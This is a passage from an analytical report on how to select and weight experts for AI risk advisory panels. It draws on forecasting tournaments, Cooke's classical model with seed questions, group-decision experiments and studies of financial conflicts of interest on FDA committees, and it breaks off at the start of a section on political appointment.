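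In reciprocal scoring, people predict what a separate group of accurate forecasters will say, so they have a reason to think about what well-informed people would conclude, even on a question about 2045.

This makes both methods attractive for risks whose outcomes will be known too late to score forecasts against, but the methods can only be as good as the group's forecast. Members of the Good Judgment Project regularly learned how their forecasts had turned out, which probably helped keep the group accurate. There has been no such feedback on the probability of losing control of AI in 2045, so the group could be badly wrong. A candidate who saw a danger that everyone else had missed would get a poor score, even though an advisory body may need that person.

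People's written explanations for their forecasts also help predict their accuracy. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, trained computer models on explanations written by users of a public forecasting site. The models distinguished the 500 most accurate users from the 500 least accurate about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The better forecasters wrote longer explanations, expressed more uncertainty, quoted outside sources more often and referred more to the past. Selectors could look for the same features in written applications, but the features would stop indicating skill once applicants knew to include them.

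### Would the results hold for advisers?

Most of this evidence comes from questions that resolve within about a year, whereas advisory bodies often need to look much further ahead. Some evidence suggests that skill carries over. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite results from Tetlock's study of political experts, in which short-range and long-range scores had a correlation of 0.53 for calibration and 0.44 for discrimination. A good short-range record therefore seems to be a fair guide to who will do better over several years. But even the better forecasters may not be very accurate at that range, since Tetlock found that hardly anyone could do much better than chance at five years.

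The people in these studies were also quite unlike the members of the UN and EU panels. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project were 36 on average, and 83% were men. Most were American, and few are likely to have been leading scientists. Tetlock's experts are a closer match, and their accuracy was also fairly consistent across subjects. Their calibration within their own specialty correlated at 0.39 with their calibration outside it, and their discrimination correlated at 0.31. These correlations are high enough to make a general forecasting record useful, but too low for it to replace evidence from the expert's own field. Superforecasters' record on AI, which a later section covers, is a more direct test.

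Professional experience doesn't seem to be a substitute for tournament methods. Kokotajlo quotes the project's claim that it did 25 to 30% better than a prediction market of intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. (In a prediction market, people trade on what will happen, and the price serves as the forecast.) This compares two groups' combined forecasts, so it is little evidence of how any one analyst would have done.

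Finally, everyone in these tournaments knew they were being scored. The Good Judgment Project published leaderboards of the top 10% in each group, and many of its best forecasters returned to their questions repeatedly. Their results show what people can do when they try hard and expect to be checked. A professor who reads a panel's papers hurriedly may do much worse than their tournament score suggests. Tournaments also favour people with time to spare, so a busy scientist who rarely updated their forecasts might rank low despite excellent judgement.

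Seed questions, which come from an expert's own field and have answers the organisers already know, would take much less of a candidate's time.

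## Can experts be weighted by questions with known answers?

Roger Cooke, a mathematician formerly at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model, which weights experts by their answers to seed questions. These are questions about the experts' own subject whose answers are already known. Each expert takes a short test made up of them, and the results determine how much that expert counts in the group's combined answer.

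The seed questions should resemble the questions the organisers want answered. In a typical case, *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), a facilitator wrote seed questions about past changes in food prices, then asked the same experts about future changes. The experts who answered the seed questions best had the most weight in the estimates of future changes.

### How the scoring works

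An expert answers each seed question with three values. They think the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the lowest value, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest. The three values divide the possible answers into four bins. Over many questions, if the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers will fall in the bottom bin, 45% in each of the middle bins and 5% in the top bin.

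Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions:

| | Below the 5% value | Between 5% and 50% | Between 50% and 95% | Above the 95% value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected count | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Careful expert | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Overconfident expert | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

The overconfident expert's ranges should have contained about nine of the ten true answers, but they contained four. To turn the counts into a score, the organisers first measure how far they are from the expected ones:

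Distance = 2 × the sum over the four bins of [count × ln(count ÷ expected count)]

This gives 0.89 for the careful expert and 15.0 for the overconfident one. The organisers then look up the distance in a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom (three because the counts must add up to ten, so any three of them determine the fourth). The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would be at least this far from the expected counts by chance. The careful expert scores about 0.83 and the overconfident one about 0.002. No expert could score above 0.83 on ten questions, because a perfect match would require fractional numbers of answers in the bins.

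The score measures the strength of the evidence against an expert, which depends on the number of questions and the size of the errors. If the overconfident expert kept the same proportions over 20 questions, the score would fall from 0.002 to about 0.000001.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so a second score, for information, rewards narrow ones. For each question, the organisers find the smallest interval that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and extend it by 10% at each end. They then compare the expert's bins with this background interval:

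Information = the sum over the four bins of [expected share × ln(expected share ÷ bin's share of the background interval)]

On an interval from 0 to 100, the careful expert's answers of 20, 50 and 80 get an information score of 0.23, and the overconfident expert's answers of 40, 50 and 60 get 1.15. The organisers average each expert's information scores over all the questions and multiply the average by the calibration score to get the expert's weight. If the two experts gave similar ranges on every question, the careful one's weight would be 0.83 × 0.23 = 0.19 and the overconfident one's 0.0018 × 1.15 = 0.002, so the careful expert would count about 90 times as much. Narrow ranges therefore affect the weighting mainly between experts who are similarly well calibrated.

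Finally, the organisers set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to anyone below it. They choose the minimum that makes the combined answer score best on the seed questions. In 12 of 33 studies that Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed, the most commonly used version of the method gave all the weight to one expert. If the UN did this with its 40-member panel, the panel's estimate of a risk could be one person's opinion. That would be hard to defend to the other 36 countries with members on the panel.

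### Performance weights and equal weights

Governments and regulators have used the method for decades. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) list the European Commission, the British government and the US Environmental Protection Agency among the organisations that commissioned the 33 studies, which date from 2006 to early 2015. Earlier, the EU and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used it to study how material from a nuclear accident would spread through the air. The World Health Organization used it with 72 experts to estimate how much disease comes from food.

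*Expert Elicitation*, by Colson and Cooke, reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate by the method's own test, so testing them was worthwhile. It is harder to establish whether weighting experts by their scores works better than weighting them equally.

Performance weights beat equal weights on the seed questions in 32 of the 33 studies, but this is weak evidence because the organisers had chosen the weights to do well on those questions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes this criticism of Cooke's earlier comparisons, and adds that judging the method by its own scoring formula may also have favoured it.

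Colson and Cooke dealt with the first problem by cross-validation. They set the weights using about 80% of a study's seed questions, tested the combined answer on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. On those remaining questions, performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about one time in a thousand. The combined score was typically 1.44 times as high as with equal weights, down from 3.36 times on the questions used to set the weights. The ratio varied from 0.44 to 7.5 between studies, and equal weights scored higher in seven, including one of ice sheets.

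The average gain came from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, performance weights scored about a quarter lower than equal weights on calibration, but about twice as high on information. Colson and Cooke consider the loss of calibration small, because individual experts' calibration scores often differ by a factor of thousands. But a panel that is supposed to warn of extreme outcomes might reasonably prefer the wider ranges that equal weights produce.

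Other researchers have found less of an advantage. Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether the gain would hold on new questions. He removed one seed question at a time from 14 studies and predicted it using weights based on the others. Performance weights did better in nine of the studies, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

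Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If a researcher removes one of the tails, the remaining record favours the first expert by four to one, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail a 32% chance. Removing a head instead favours the second expert and gives the missing head a 32% chance, so performance weighting does badly whichever result the researcher removes.

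Justin Eggstaff and colleagues, whose work Colson and Cooke built on, gave the best answer to the objection about the scoring formula. They tested which weighting method produced a middle value closer to the truth, a comparison that does not involve the formula. Performance weights came closer than equal weights 74% of the time, although the 75 million comparisons reused questions from only 62 studies. Overall, the evidence favours performance weights, but by much less than the early results suggested. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote some of the most favourable research, so a large test by someone else would be valuable.

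### Seed questions about AI

AI safety institutes already have material for such questions, because they test models before release and do not publish everything they find. An institute could ask a panel's members what share of its hacking tasks an unreleased model completed, or how many hours its testers needed to get past the model's safeguards. But a member who works for the developer might already know the answers. Some members of the UN panel work for AI companies, so its organisers would need questions about several companies' models and would have to excuse those members from questions about their own employer's models.

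Experts can be badly wrong about such results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected it after 2030. The researchers then had the test run and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level by April 2025. If they had run the test first, they would have had a seed question closely connected to the risk they were studying, because the median expert thought this capability would raise the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%.

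The organisers would also need seed questions that are not too closely related, because the calibration score assumes that the questions are independent. If all ten are about one model and it turns out to be unexpectedly capable, the true answers may land in everyone's top bins, and a well-calibrated expert will look overconfident because of one surprise. In simulations by Calleo (2026), reported in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, a test that should have rejected 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% when the questions were related.

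Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps. Calleo calculates that if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can provide more information than about 15 independent ones. Correcting for this correlation can change an individual expert's score a lot. If the overconfident expert's ten questions provided only as much information as five independent ones, the calibration score would rise from 0.002 to about 0.06, which is too high to rule out bad luck. An institute would do better to take its seed questions from different developers, years and types of test.

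### Recent studies of AI risk

No published study of AI risk from 2025 or 2026 seems to have weighted its experts by their performance on seed questions. Some studies come close to doing so, and others show what the method might have added.

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how much AI would help a criminal group create malware. They told the experts that the group had a 25% chance of success without AI, then described increasingly difficult hacking tasks and asked what the chance would be if a model could solve each one. The experts made private estimates, discussed them and revised them. The researchers weighted the experts equally, after leaving out two who had misunderstood the question.

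The experts worked in two groups, which reached different conclusions. For the fourth of the five tasks, final estimates in one group were between 55% and 60%, while both estimates in the other were 33%. The first group thought a model that could solve such tasks would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought real malware development was much messier than the tasks. With equal weights, the average depends heavily on how many people happened to be in each group. Seed questions would have given the researchers some evidence about whose estimates to trust.

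Later studies have required much more work from their experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) required each expert to make 50 estimates for a single ransomware scenario, each with a range and written reasons. Ten seed questions would have added about a fifth to that work. The 272 participants in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) qualified by having at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial research contributions.

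*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, is the nearest thing to a seed-question study. In 2025 they asked 77 people to predict the results of an unfinished trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in making a virus, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Nobody knew the answers yet, but Colson and Cooke count a question as a seed question if its answer will be known afterwards. The same people estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage.

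Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions and compared the 15 most accurate people with the whole group. The median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.18% among the top 15 and 0.3% overall. They used the scores only for this comparison, not to weight anyone. The top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, so giving weight only to them would have excluded all 17 virologists. The 12 questions may also have been closely related. Novices did worse than most people expected both with and without AI, so anyone who expected novices to do badly would probably have done well on several questions.

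### Events without precedent

Even in ordinary fields, researchers rarely find out whether experts who do well on seed questions also do better on the questions of interest. Colson and Cooke point out that the answers to the questions of interest are seldom observed, which is why researchers consult experts. Their cross-validation shows that skill on some seed questions predicts skill on other seed questions from the same study. Applying that result to the questions of interest requires assuming that they are similar to the seed questions.

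The assumption is reasonable for food prices but much less so for a catastrophe that has never happened. Someone may predict a model's test scores accurately because they know the tests well, and still have little idea what a criminal group or a government would do with the model. Murray and colleagues' two groups disagreed about this. Members of both might have predicted the test scores equally well, in which case seed questions about scores would not have settled the disagreement.

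Ten seed questions also provide almost no evidence of how well an expert judges very small probabilities. The classical model checks whether true answers fall outside an expert's 5% and 95% values about as often as they should. An expert who passes that check could still be wrong by a factor of ten about an event they consider a 0.3% risk. Yes-or-no questions would not help much. If an expert gave ten separate events a 0.3% chance each and the true chance was 3%, there would be a 74% probability that none of them happened, and the expert's estimates would appear accurate.

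Anca Hanea, one of Hemming's co-authors on the reef study, defends using expert judgement for new threats. In an interview for ISRM's *Structured Expert Judgment*, Hanea says statistical methods are insufficient for predicting something that has never happened, because historical data do not fit the situation. That is a good reason to ask experts, but it does not help identify which ones to believe.

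A partial solution is to break an unprecedented event into steps and test experts on the steps that have data. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, suggest checking risk models in a similar way, by comparing a model's estimates for particular steps with trials that measure how much AI helps novices. The same trials could supply seed questions. An institute could then give more weight to one person on whether novices can carry out a laboratory procedure and to another on how quickly a company would detect an intrusion. It would still have no performance data for weighting opinions on how often people would attempt an attack that nobody has tried.

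## How much depends on the mix of members and the way they work together?

An advisory body gives joint advice, so its accuracy depends on how well each member judges, whether members make the same mistakes, and how their opinions change when they meet. A panel of the 40 best individual judges could be less accurate than a panel of slightly weaker judges who make different mistakes.

### Why an average can beat the people in it

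Suppose four experts estimate how many hours testers will need to get past a new model's safeguards. Their average estimate is 55 hours, and the testers end up needing 50.

| Estimate | Squared error (from 50) | Squared distance from the group's average (55) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 400 | 625 |
| 40 | 100 | 225 |
| 65 | 225 | 100 |
| 85 | 1,225 | 900 |
| Average of the column | 487.5 | 462.5 |

The group's average is wrong by 5, so its squared error is 25, which is exactly 487.5 − 462.5. This always works:

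Squared error of the group's average = members' average squared error − variance of their estimates

This is because each member's error is the member's distance from the group's average plus the group's own error, which is the same for everyone. The distances above and below the average cancel out, so the average squared error equals the variance plus the group's squared error. The Brier score is also a squared error, so the same equation applies to probabilities.

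Since a variance is never negative, the group's average can't have a larger squared error than its members have on average. It can still be less accurate than the best member's estimate. A second group estimates 55, 60, 65 and 70. Its members are better judges individually, with an average squared error of 187.5. But they all guess too high and the variance of their estimates is only 31.25, so the group's squared error is 156.25, about six times that of the first group.

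However, disagreement has no value in itself. If the fourth expert in the first group had said 125 instead of 85, the variance would have nearly tripled, but the group's squared error would have risen from 25 to 225. Appointing someone only because they disagree with everyone may make the panel worse.

### Shared error

The members of the second group share an error, which is common among people who rely on the same information. If one member's errors tend to go in the same direction as another's, averaging removes less of them. For members who are equally accurate:

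Variance of the average's error = variance of one member's error × [r + (1 − r) ÷ n]

Here n is the number of members and r is the correlation between any two members' errors. The table shows the variance of the average's error as a share of the variance of one member's error.

| Members | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
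| 40 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.32 |

If members' errors have a correlation of 0.3, going from 10 members to 40 only reduces the variance of their average from 0.37 to 0.32, and no number of members can bring it below 0.3. Ten people whose errors correlate at 0.1 would do better than a panel of any size whose errors correlate at 0.3. If the members also lean the same way on every question, averaging does not remove that bias.

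The Great Barrier Reef study suggests that shared error is a problem. Hemming and colleagues compared groups of five to nine people with the average of all 58 who finished the study. If everyone's errors had been independent, the average of all 58 would have had about a third of the error of a group of seven. But before any discussion, the typical group's error score was 0.032, and the score for all 58 together was 0.030. Adding about 50 people barely reduced the error, probably because many participants relied on the same monitoring data and the same ideas about the reef.

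Experts on frontier AI may have even more in common. Many read the same papers, use the same public tests and depend on what a few companies disclose about their models. Members with ties to the same company may have still more in common (see the next section). A panel could reduce shared errors by including people who work from different evidence, such as a researcher who runs laboratory trials with novices, a cybercrime investigator and an analyst of trends in test scores.

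### Diversity of people and diversity of evidence

The UN and EU rules on nationality and gender may reduce the errors members share, but only if people of different nationalities or genders tend to make different mistakes. Marcoci and colleagues call demographic diversity a "pragmatic proxy" for differences in how people think, but they do not measure how good a proxy it is.

Choosing members from different fields may bring in a wider range of sources than choosing them from different countries, though the latter can add local knowledge. Two machine-learning researchers from different continents may have trained in the same laboratory, whereas a machine-learning researcher is likely to share few sources with a criminologist, even one from the same city.

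Studies of committees provide little evidence that a demographic mix improves accuracy by itself, though they were not designed to test this. In the experiments on group decisions described below, the balance of men and women had no detectable effect on a group's score. Research on the Bank of England's interest-rate committee found no significant differences in expertise by age, possession of a PhD or previous career. A mix could still help, because two kinds of people can be equally accurate on average but make different mistakes. A panel could test this by collecting private forecasts from its members and, once the outcomes are known, checking whether errors correlate more strongly within a nationality or within a discipline.

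There is clearer evidence that people who share the same information can still reach different conclusions if they have different theories. Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2023), in *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, studied transcripts of 268 meetings held between 1966 and 1990 by the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. About 18 people took part in a typical meeting. Everyone received the same staff forecasts, but these explained little of the disagreement about what to do. Much of it came from different beliefs about how the economy works. Some participants thought higher interest rates mainly reduced inflation, and others thought they mainly destroyed jobs.

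A selector looking for members who reason differently would have to ask candidates how they reason, because their nationality would not show it. For example, two AI researchers who accept the same test results may disagree about the risk because one expects criminals to adapt quickly and the other expects practical obstacles to stop them.

### Experiments on group decisions

Most committees decide by talking rather than by averaging numbers. Alan Blinder, an economist and former vice-chair of the Federal Reserve Board, wanted to know whether this produced better decisions than one person would make alone. *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Blinder and Morgan, 2000) reports two experiments that tested this, mostly on Princeton undergraduates.

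In the first, a computer drew balls from an electronic urn that was half red and half blue. At some point in the first ten draws, one colour's share rose to 70%, and the students had to guess which colour. A correct guess earned 60 points, and students lost one point for each draw they delayed after the change. In each of 20 sessions, five students alternated between playing alone and playing as a group, starting alone.

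Groups guessed the colour correctly 89.3% of the time and individuals 84.3%. Groups needed about as many draws as individuals, although Blinder and Morgan had expected them to be slower. Practice does not explain the whole difference, because scores rose each time the students joined a group and fell each time they went back to playing alone.

The second experiment was closer to a real committee's work. Students set interest rates in a simulated economy for 20 rounds, each representing three months, and tried to keep unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2%. Early on, an unannounced shock pushed the economy off course. Blinder and Morgan (2008) report in *Leadership in Groups* that groups of five averaged 88.3 points out of 100 and individuals 85.3. When they repeated the experiment with 252 students at Berkeley, groups averaged 86.6 and individuals 81.1.

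The Berkeley experiment also varied the groups. Its results are a warning against expecting too much from size or from a brilliant chair:

- Groups of eight scored only 1.3 points more than groups of four, after accounting for the members' ability.
- Groups led by their best individual player did no better than groups without a leader. These leaders had outscored the others by 10.8 points on average when playing alone, and they could break ties.
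- A wider spread of individual scores within a group made no difference.
- Groups with abler members did better, but only until the members' average individual score reached about 80, slightly above the overall average of 77.

The last result resembles the evidence on credentials, which help up to a point and then add little. But the participants were undergraduates who worked together for part of a 90-minute session, and Blinder and Morgan acknowledge that this left limited scope for leadership. A chair who recruits the writers and settles the wording over several months has much more influence.

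The reason the groups did better is not fully clear. The 2005 journal version of *Are two heads better than one?* rules out the simplest explanations, that a group just follows its average, middle or best player. In *Committees versus individuals*, Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005) report a similar experiment at the London School of Economics. They attribute some of the improvement to majority voting and a significant further part to members sharing information and seeing one another's votes.

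These experiments are good evidence that a group usually beats its average member on a task with clear goals and quick feedback, but AI panels usually have neither.

### Insiders and outsiders at the Bank of England

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee has nine members, each with one vote. Five are senior executives of the Bank. The finance minister appoints the other four from outside, partly to bring in different thinking. Those who appoint AI panels face a similar choice between people who work in AI laboratories or government institutes and people who do not.

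Hansen, McMahon and Velasco Rivera (2014), in *Preferences or private assessments on a monetary policy committee?*, analysed votes by 13 internal and 14 external members at 142 meetings between 1997 and 2009. They estimated the noise in each group's reading of the economy, separately from any general preference for high or low rates. Internal members' readings were less noisy, at 0.39 compared with 0.54 for external members, but the difference could be very small (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.30).

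They also simulated committees of different sizes. When the state of the economy was most uncertain, a committee of five internal members was 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to make the correct decision than a single internal member. Adding four more raised the probability by only another 1 to 3 points. They concluded that a fairly small committee of well-informed insiders would work well.

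That conclusion is weaker than it seems, because nobody can observe which interest rate was correct. The researchers inferred it from the votes and from the expectations of economists and financial markets. Their model also assumes that members' errors are independent, given the true state of the economy. If the five executives shared an error because they worked in the same building with the same staff, their agreement could appear as accuracy in the model. In earlier work on this committee, two of the three researchers found the external members more precise. The votes therefore don't establish whether insiders judge better, and an AI panel should be cautious about treating agreement among laboratory staff as proof of expertise.

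### Can review panels pick the best research?

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, uses about 200 committees of scientists to judge grant applications. Up to three reviewers first score each application. The committee discusses the stronger ones, and then every member submits an anonymous final score. The NIH averages these scores and converts them to a percentile, where 0 is the best.

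In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared these percentiles with the later output of 137,215 grants funded between 1980 and 2008. After they accounted for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, experience and institution, a score one standard deviation worse, or about 10 percentile points, was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. The committees therefore seem to have used relevant information that was not on the CV.

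In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall objected that the data included many grants with scores too poor to win funding today. They reanalysed only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better. Among these, the score explained less than 1% of the variation in citations, a correlation of about 0.09. Given one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, choosing by the committee's score would identify the more-cited one about 54% of the time. Even among grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations. Only grants at the 2nd percentile or better clearly stood out.

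The two results are compatible because citations vary so much between grants. The average is 291 per grant, with a standard deviation of 574. Fifteen percent fewer is about 44 citations, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. That difference is easy to detect across 100,000 grants but almost useless for choosing between two of them. Jeremy Berg, who had done a similar analysis at one NIH institute, said in the Science News article *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* that there was "a lot of scatter at every score".

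Citations are an imperfect measure of good science, and neither study could follow applications that the NIH rejected. Still, judging by these results, committees can probably separate strong candidates from weak ones, but they may be little better than chance at ranking the strong ones. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers identify the top 20% of applications and that the NIH then choose among these at random or according to its priorities.

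### Private estimates before discussion

In an open discussion, the first or most senior person to speak can influence everyone else before they have committed themselves. Marcoci and colleagues list other risks, including overconfidence and a failure to mention facts that only one person knows. Structured elicitation tries to keep the benefits of discussion while reducing these risks. A common version, the IDEA protocol, has four steps:

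1. Each expert studies the question and privately writes down an estimate.
2. An organiser shows the group all the estimates without names.
3. The experts discuss their evidence and what the question means.
4. Each expert privately revises the estimate, and the organiser averages the results.

In Hemming and colleagues' study, participants held their discussion by email over ten days. Of the 58 people who stayed to the end, 44 changed at least one best estimate, and 36 of those became more accurate overall. The typical group's ranges contained the truth 69% of the time before discussion and 77% afterwards, close to the target of 80%.

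Some of the improvement came from correcting misunderstandings. One participant had estimated 60 starfish per survey tow on one reef, noticed the mistake during the discussion and changed the estimate to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. The wide variation in first answers also helped the researchers discover that two of their questions were ambiguous. A panel that went straight to a group discussion might never have discovered that its members were interpreting the questions differently.

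Wintle and colleagues used the same procedure face to face, with five groups of five people judging whether research findings would replicate. Of 625 individual judgements, 254 improved after discussion, 121 got worse and 250 stayed the same. The average Brier score fell by 0.03 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.04), and 20 of the 25 people became more accurate.

Neither study had a control group that revised its estimates without discussion, so a second look at the questions might have produced some of the gain. The Good Judgment Project provides stronger evidence that working together helps, because it randomly assigned forecasters to teams. None of these studies directly compared open discussion with private estimates followed by discussion, and Blinder and Morgan's students talked freely and still beat individuals. The case for private estimates is that they are easy to collect, protect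 against the influence of senior members, and leave a record of what members thought before hearing from their colleagues.

Discussion can also make a group less accurate while improving its members' estimates on average. Suppose the four experts who began with 30, 40, 65 and 85 talk until they all agree on 65. Their average squared error falls from 487.5 to 225, but the variance falls to zero, and the group's squared error rises from 25 to 225. This is why organisers of structured elicitation encourage people to change their minds in response to evidence but do not ask them to agree.

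### What consensus can hide

Many official bodies ask for agreement. Hemming and colleagues note that the IPCC and the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which assesses species' risk of extinction, aim for consensus in group judgements but give little or no advice on how to reach it.

Requiring consensus does not necessarily make decisions worse. In Blinder and Morgan's urn experiment, groups that had to be unanimous guessed correctly 89.5% of the time, and groups that decided by majority 89.2%. The two kinds of group were hard to tell apart by watching. Once three or four students agreed, the others almost always joined them immediately. But someone told only that a group was unanimous could not know whether one or two members had started with a different answer.

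A committee's final vote can hide much of the disagreement among its members, as it does at the Federal Reserve. In *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), a summary of their research, Howes and colleagues write that participants at many meetings proposed two, three or more different policies, but formal votes against the final decision were rare. The decision followed the chair's preference almost one-for-one, and other members' preferences had much less effect.

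Voting against a decision also seems to have reduced a member's influence on later ones, even after the researchers accounted for the arguments the member made. The identity of the chair predicted dissent better than the strength of members' disagreement did. The Bank of England, by contrast, encourages its members to vote for the rate they think best and publishes each person's vote. At least one member voted against the majority in 64% of the meetings that Hansen and colleagues studied. Members of a committee with few dissenting votes may therefore still disagree considerably.

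Governments need to know about such disagreement because it can change what they should do next. Suppose two 40-member panels both give an average estimate of a 5% chance of a serious AI incident. Every member of the first panel says 5%, while 36 members of the second say 1% and four say 41%. A minister advised by the second panel should ask what the four know, or what they have misunderstood, before deciding anything. If both panels publish only an agreed sentence about a "low but significant" risk, the minister will not know to ask.

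The International AI Safety Report has some protection against this, because its chair included people with opposing views and its advisers can ask for a footnote. But to get a footnote, an adviser must object openly to a text the chair has already approved, and some will be reluctant to do that. The EU panel's majority rule for alerts can also hide disagreement. If 29 of the 60 members thought a model posed a systemic risk, the panel could not send an alert, and an outsider might not be able to tell that anyone was worried. Either body could publish its members' anonymous estimates beside the agreed text, which would show the disagreement without requiring anyone to dissent in public.

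## Do financial ties and political appointment change the advice?

Financial ties can bias several members of a panel in the same direction, and averaging their estimates does not remove that shared bias. Appointment by a politician who already knows the candidates' views can have the same effect. Researchers have hardly studied either on AI panels, but they have studied financial ties closely in US drug regulation, where outside experts vote in public on one company's product at a time.

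### Votes on new drugs

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medicine in the United States. It sometimes first asks a committee of outside experts, usually 11 to 13 people, whether the medicine is safe and effective, but it does not have to follow their advice.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It separated members with ties only to the sponsor (the company whose drug was under review) from those with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors. The results are odds ratios: the odds that a member with a given tie favours the sponsor, divided by the odds for a member with no ties. The last column of the table converts each ratio into the probability that a member with that tie favours the sponsor when a member without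 ties has a 50% chance of doing so.

| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Chance of favouring the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

The second row's small difference could easily be due to chance. The Milbank Quarterly paper *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* found that members who owned part of the sponsor, or gave paid talks for it alone, were also more likely to vote in its favour. But members who had received fees from both the sponsor and its competitors voted less favourably than members with no ties. Perhaps experts with several clients depend less on any one of them, or perhaps several companies compete to hire the most respected experts, who risk less by being critical.

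An earlier study, *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006), found a weaker pattern. It examined 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004, 76 of which included a suitable yes-or-no vote on a drug. Members with any tie were 10% more likely than colleagues at the same meeting to vote for the drug (95% confidence interval 3% to 17%). Surprisingly, the effect was clearest for ties to competitors, which would normally gain if the drug failed. Only 11 meetings could be used to study ties to the sponsor, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Lurie and colleagues suggest that either kind of tie may be a sign that a member already thinks well of the industry.

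Removing everyone with a tie would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but it would not have reversed the result at any of them. Lurie and colleagues also describe a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, outside their sample, where removing members with ties would have reversed the result. Members who had consulted for the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for members without ties. Without the consultants, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

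Panels that write clinical guidelines resemble AI panels more closely, because they synthesise research instead of voting on one product, but the evidence about them is less clear. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2020 review in which conflicts of interest were associated with a 26% higher chance of a favourable recommendation, with a confidence interval from 7% lower to 69% higher.

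### Why a biased vote can be right

These figures don't show that members with ties gave worse advice. If a drug was safe and effective, a member who voted for it out of loyalty to the company gave better advice than an independent member who voted against it. To measure any harm from these ties, researchers need to know which votes were correct.

In *FDA Advisory Committees*, Golec and Cooper (2015) tried to avoid this problem by comparing 5,719 votes with the FDA's final decisions. When the FDA approved a drug, members with financial ties were about 40% less likely than others to have voted against it. This comparison favours members who tend to vote yes, because someone who voted for every drug would never disagree with an approval, but Golec and Cooper found no such tendency in their data. The FDA's decisions are still an imperfect standard for judging the votes, because the FDA hears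 its committees' advice before it decides.

They also compared votes with the stock market's expectations, and by that measure members with and without ties did equally well. Investors try to predict what the committee and the FDA will do, so their expectations are not an independent measure of a drug's safety either.

Patient outcomes are a better test. Golec and Cooper describe a study by Susan Moffitt of drugs submitted between 1986 and 2009. Drugs that went to a committee were less likely to have safety problems once on sale than those that didn't. Among the drugs that went to a committee, however, problems were more likely if some of its members had financial ties. The ties may have led to bad advice, or the riskiest drugs may have needed specialists who had worked with the industry.

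Financial ties and expertise seem to go together. Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, found that committee members with industry ties published more and won more government research grants. They also used a statistical model to estimate each member's skill and bias from the votes, and found that ties were associated with greater skill and a greater tendency to vote for a drug. They estimate that removing the ties would change the probability of a favourable vote only slightly.

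Some of the researchers have interests of their own. The Lurie study came from Public Citizen, a campaign group that had threatened to sue the FDA to get fuller disclosure. The institute that published Golec and Cooper's report had a Pfizer lawyer on its board.

### When governments change who can sit

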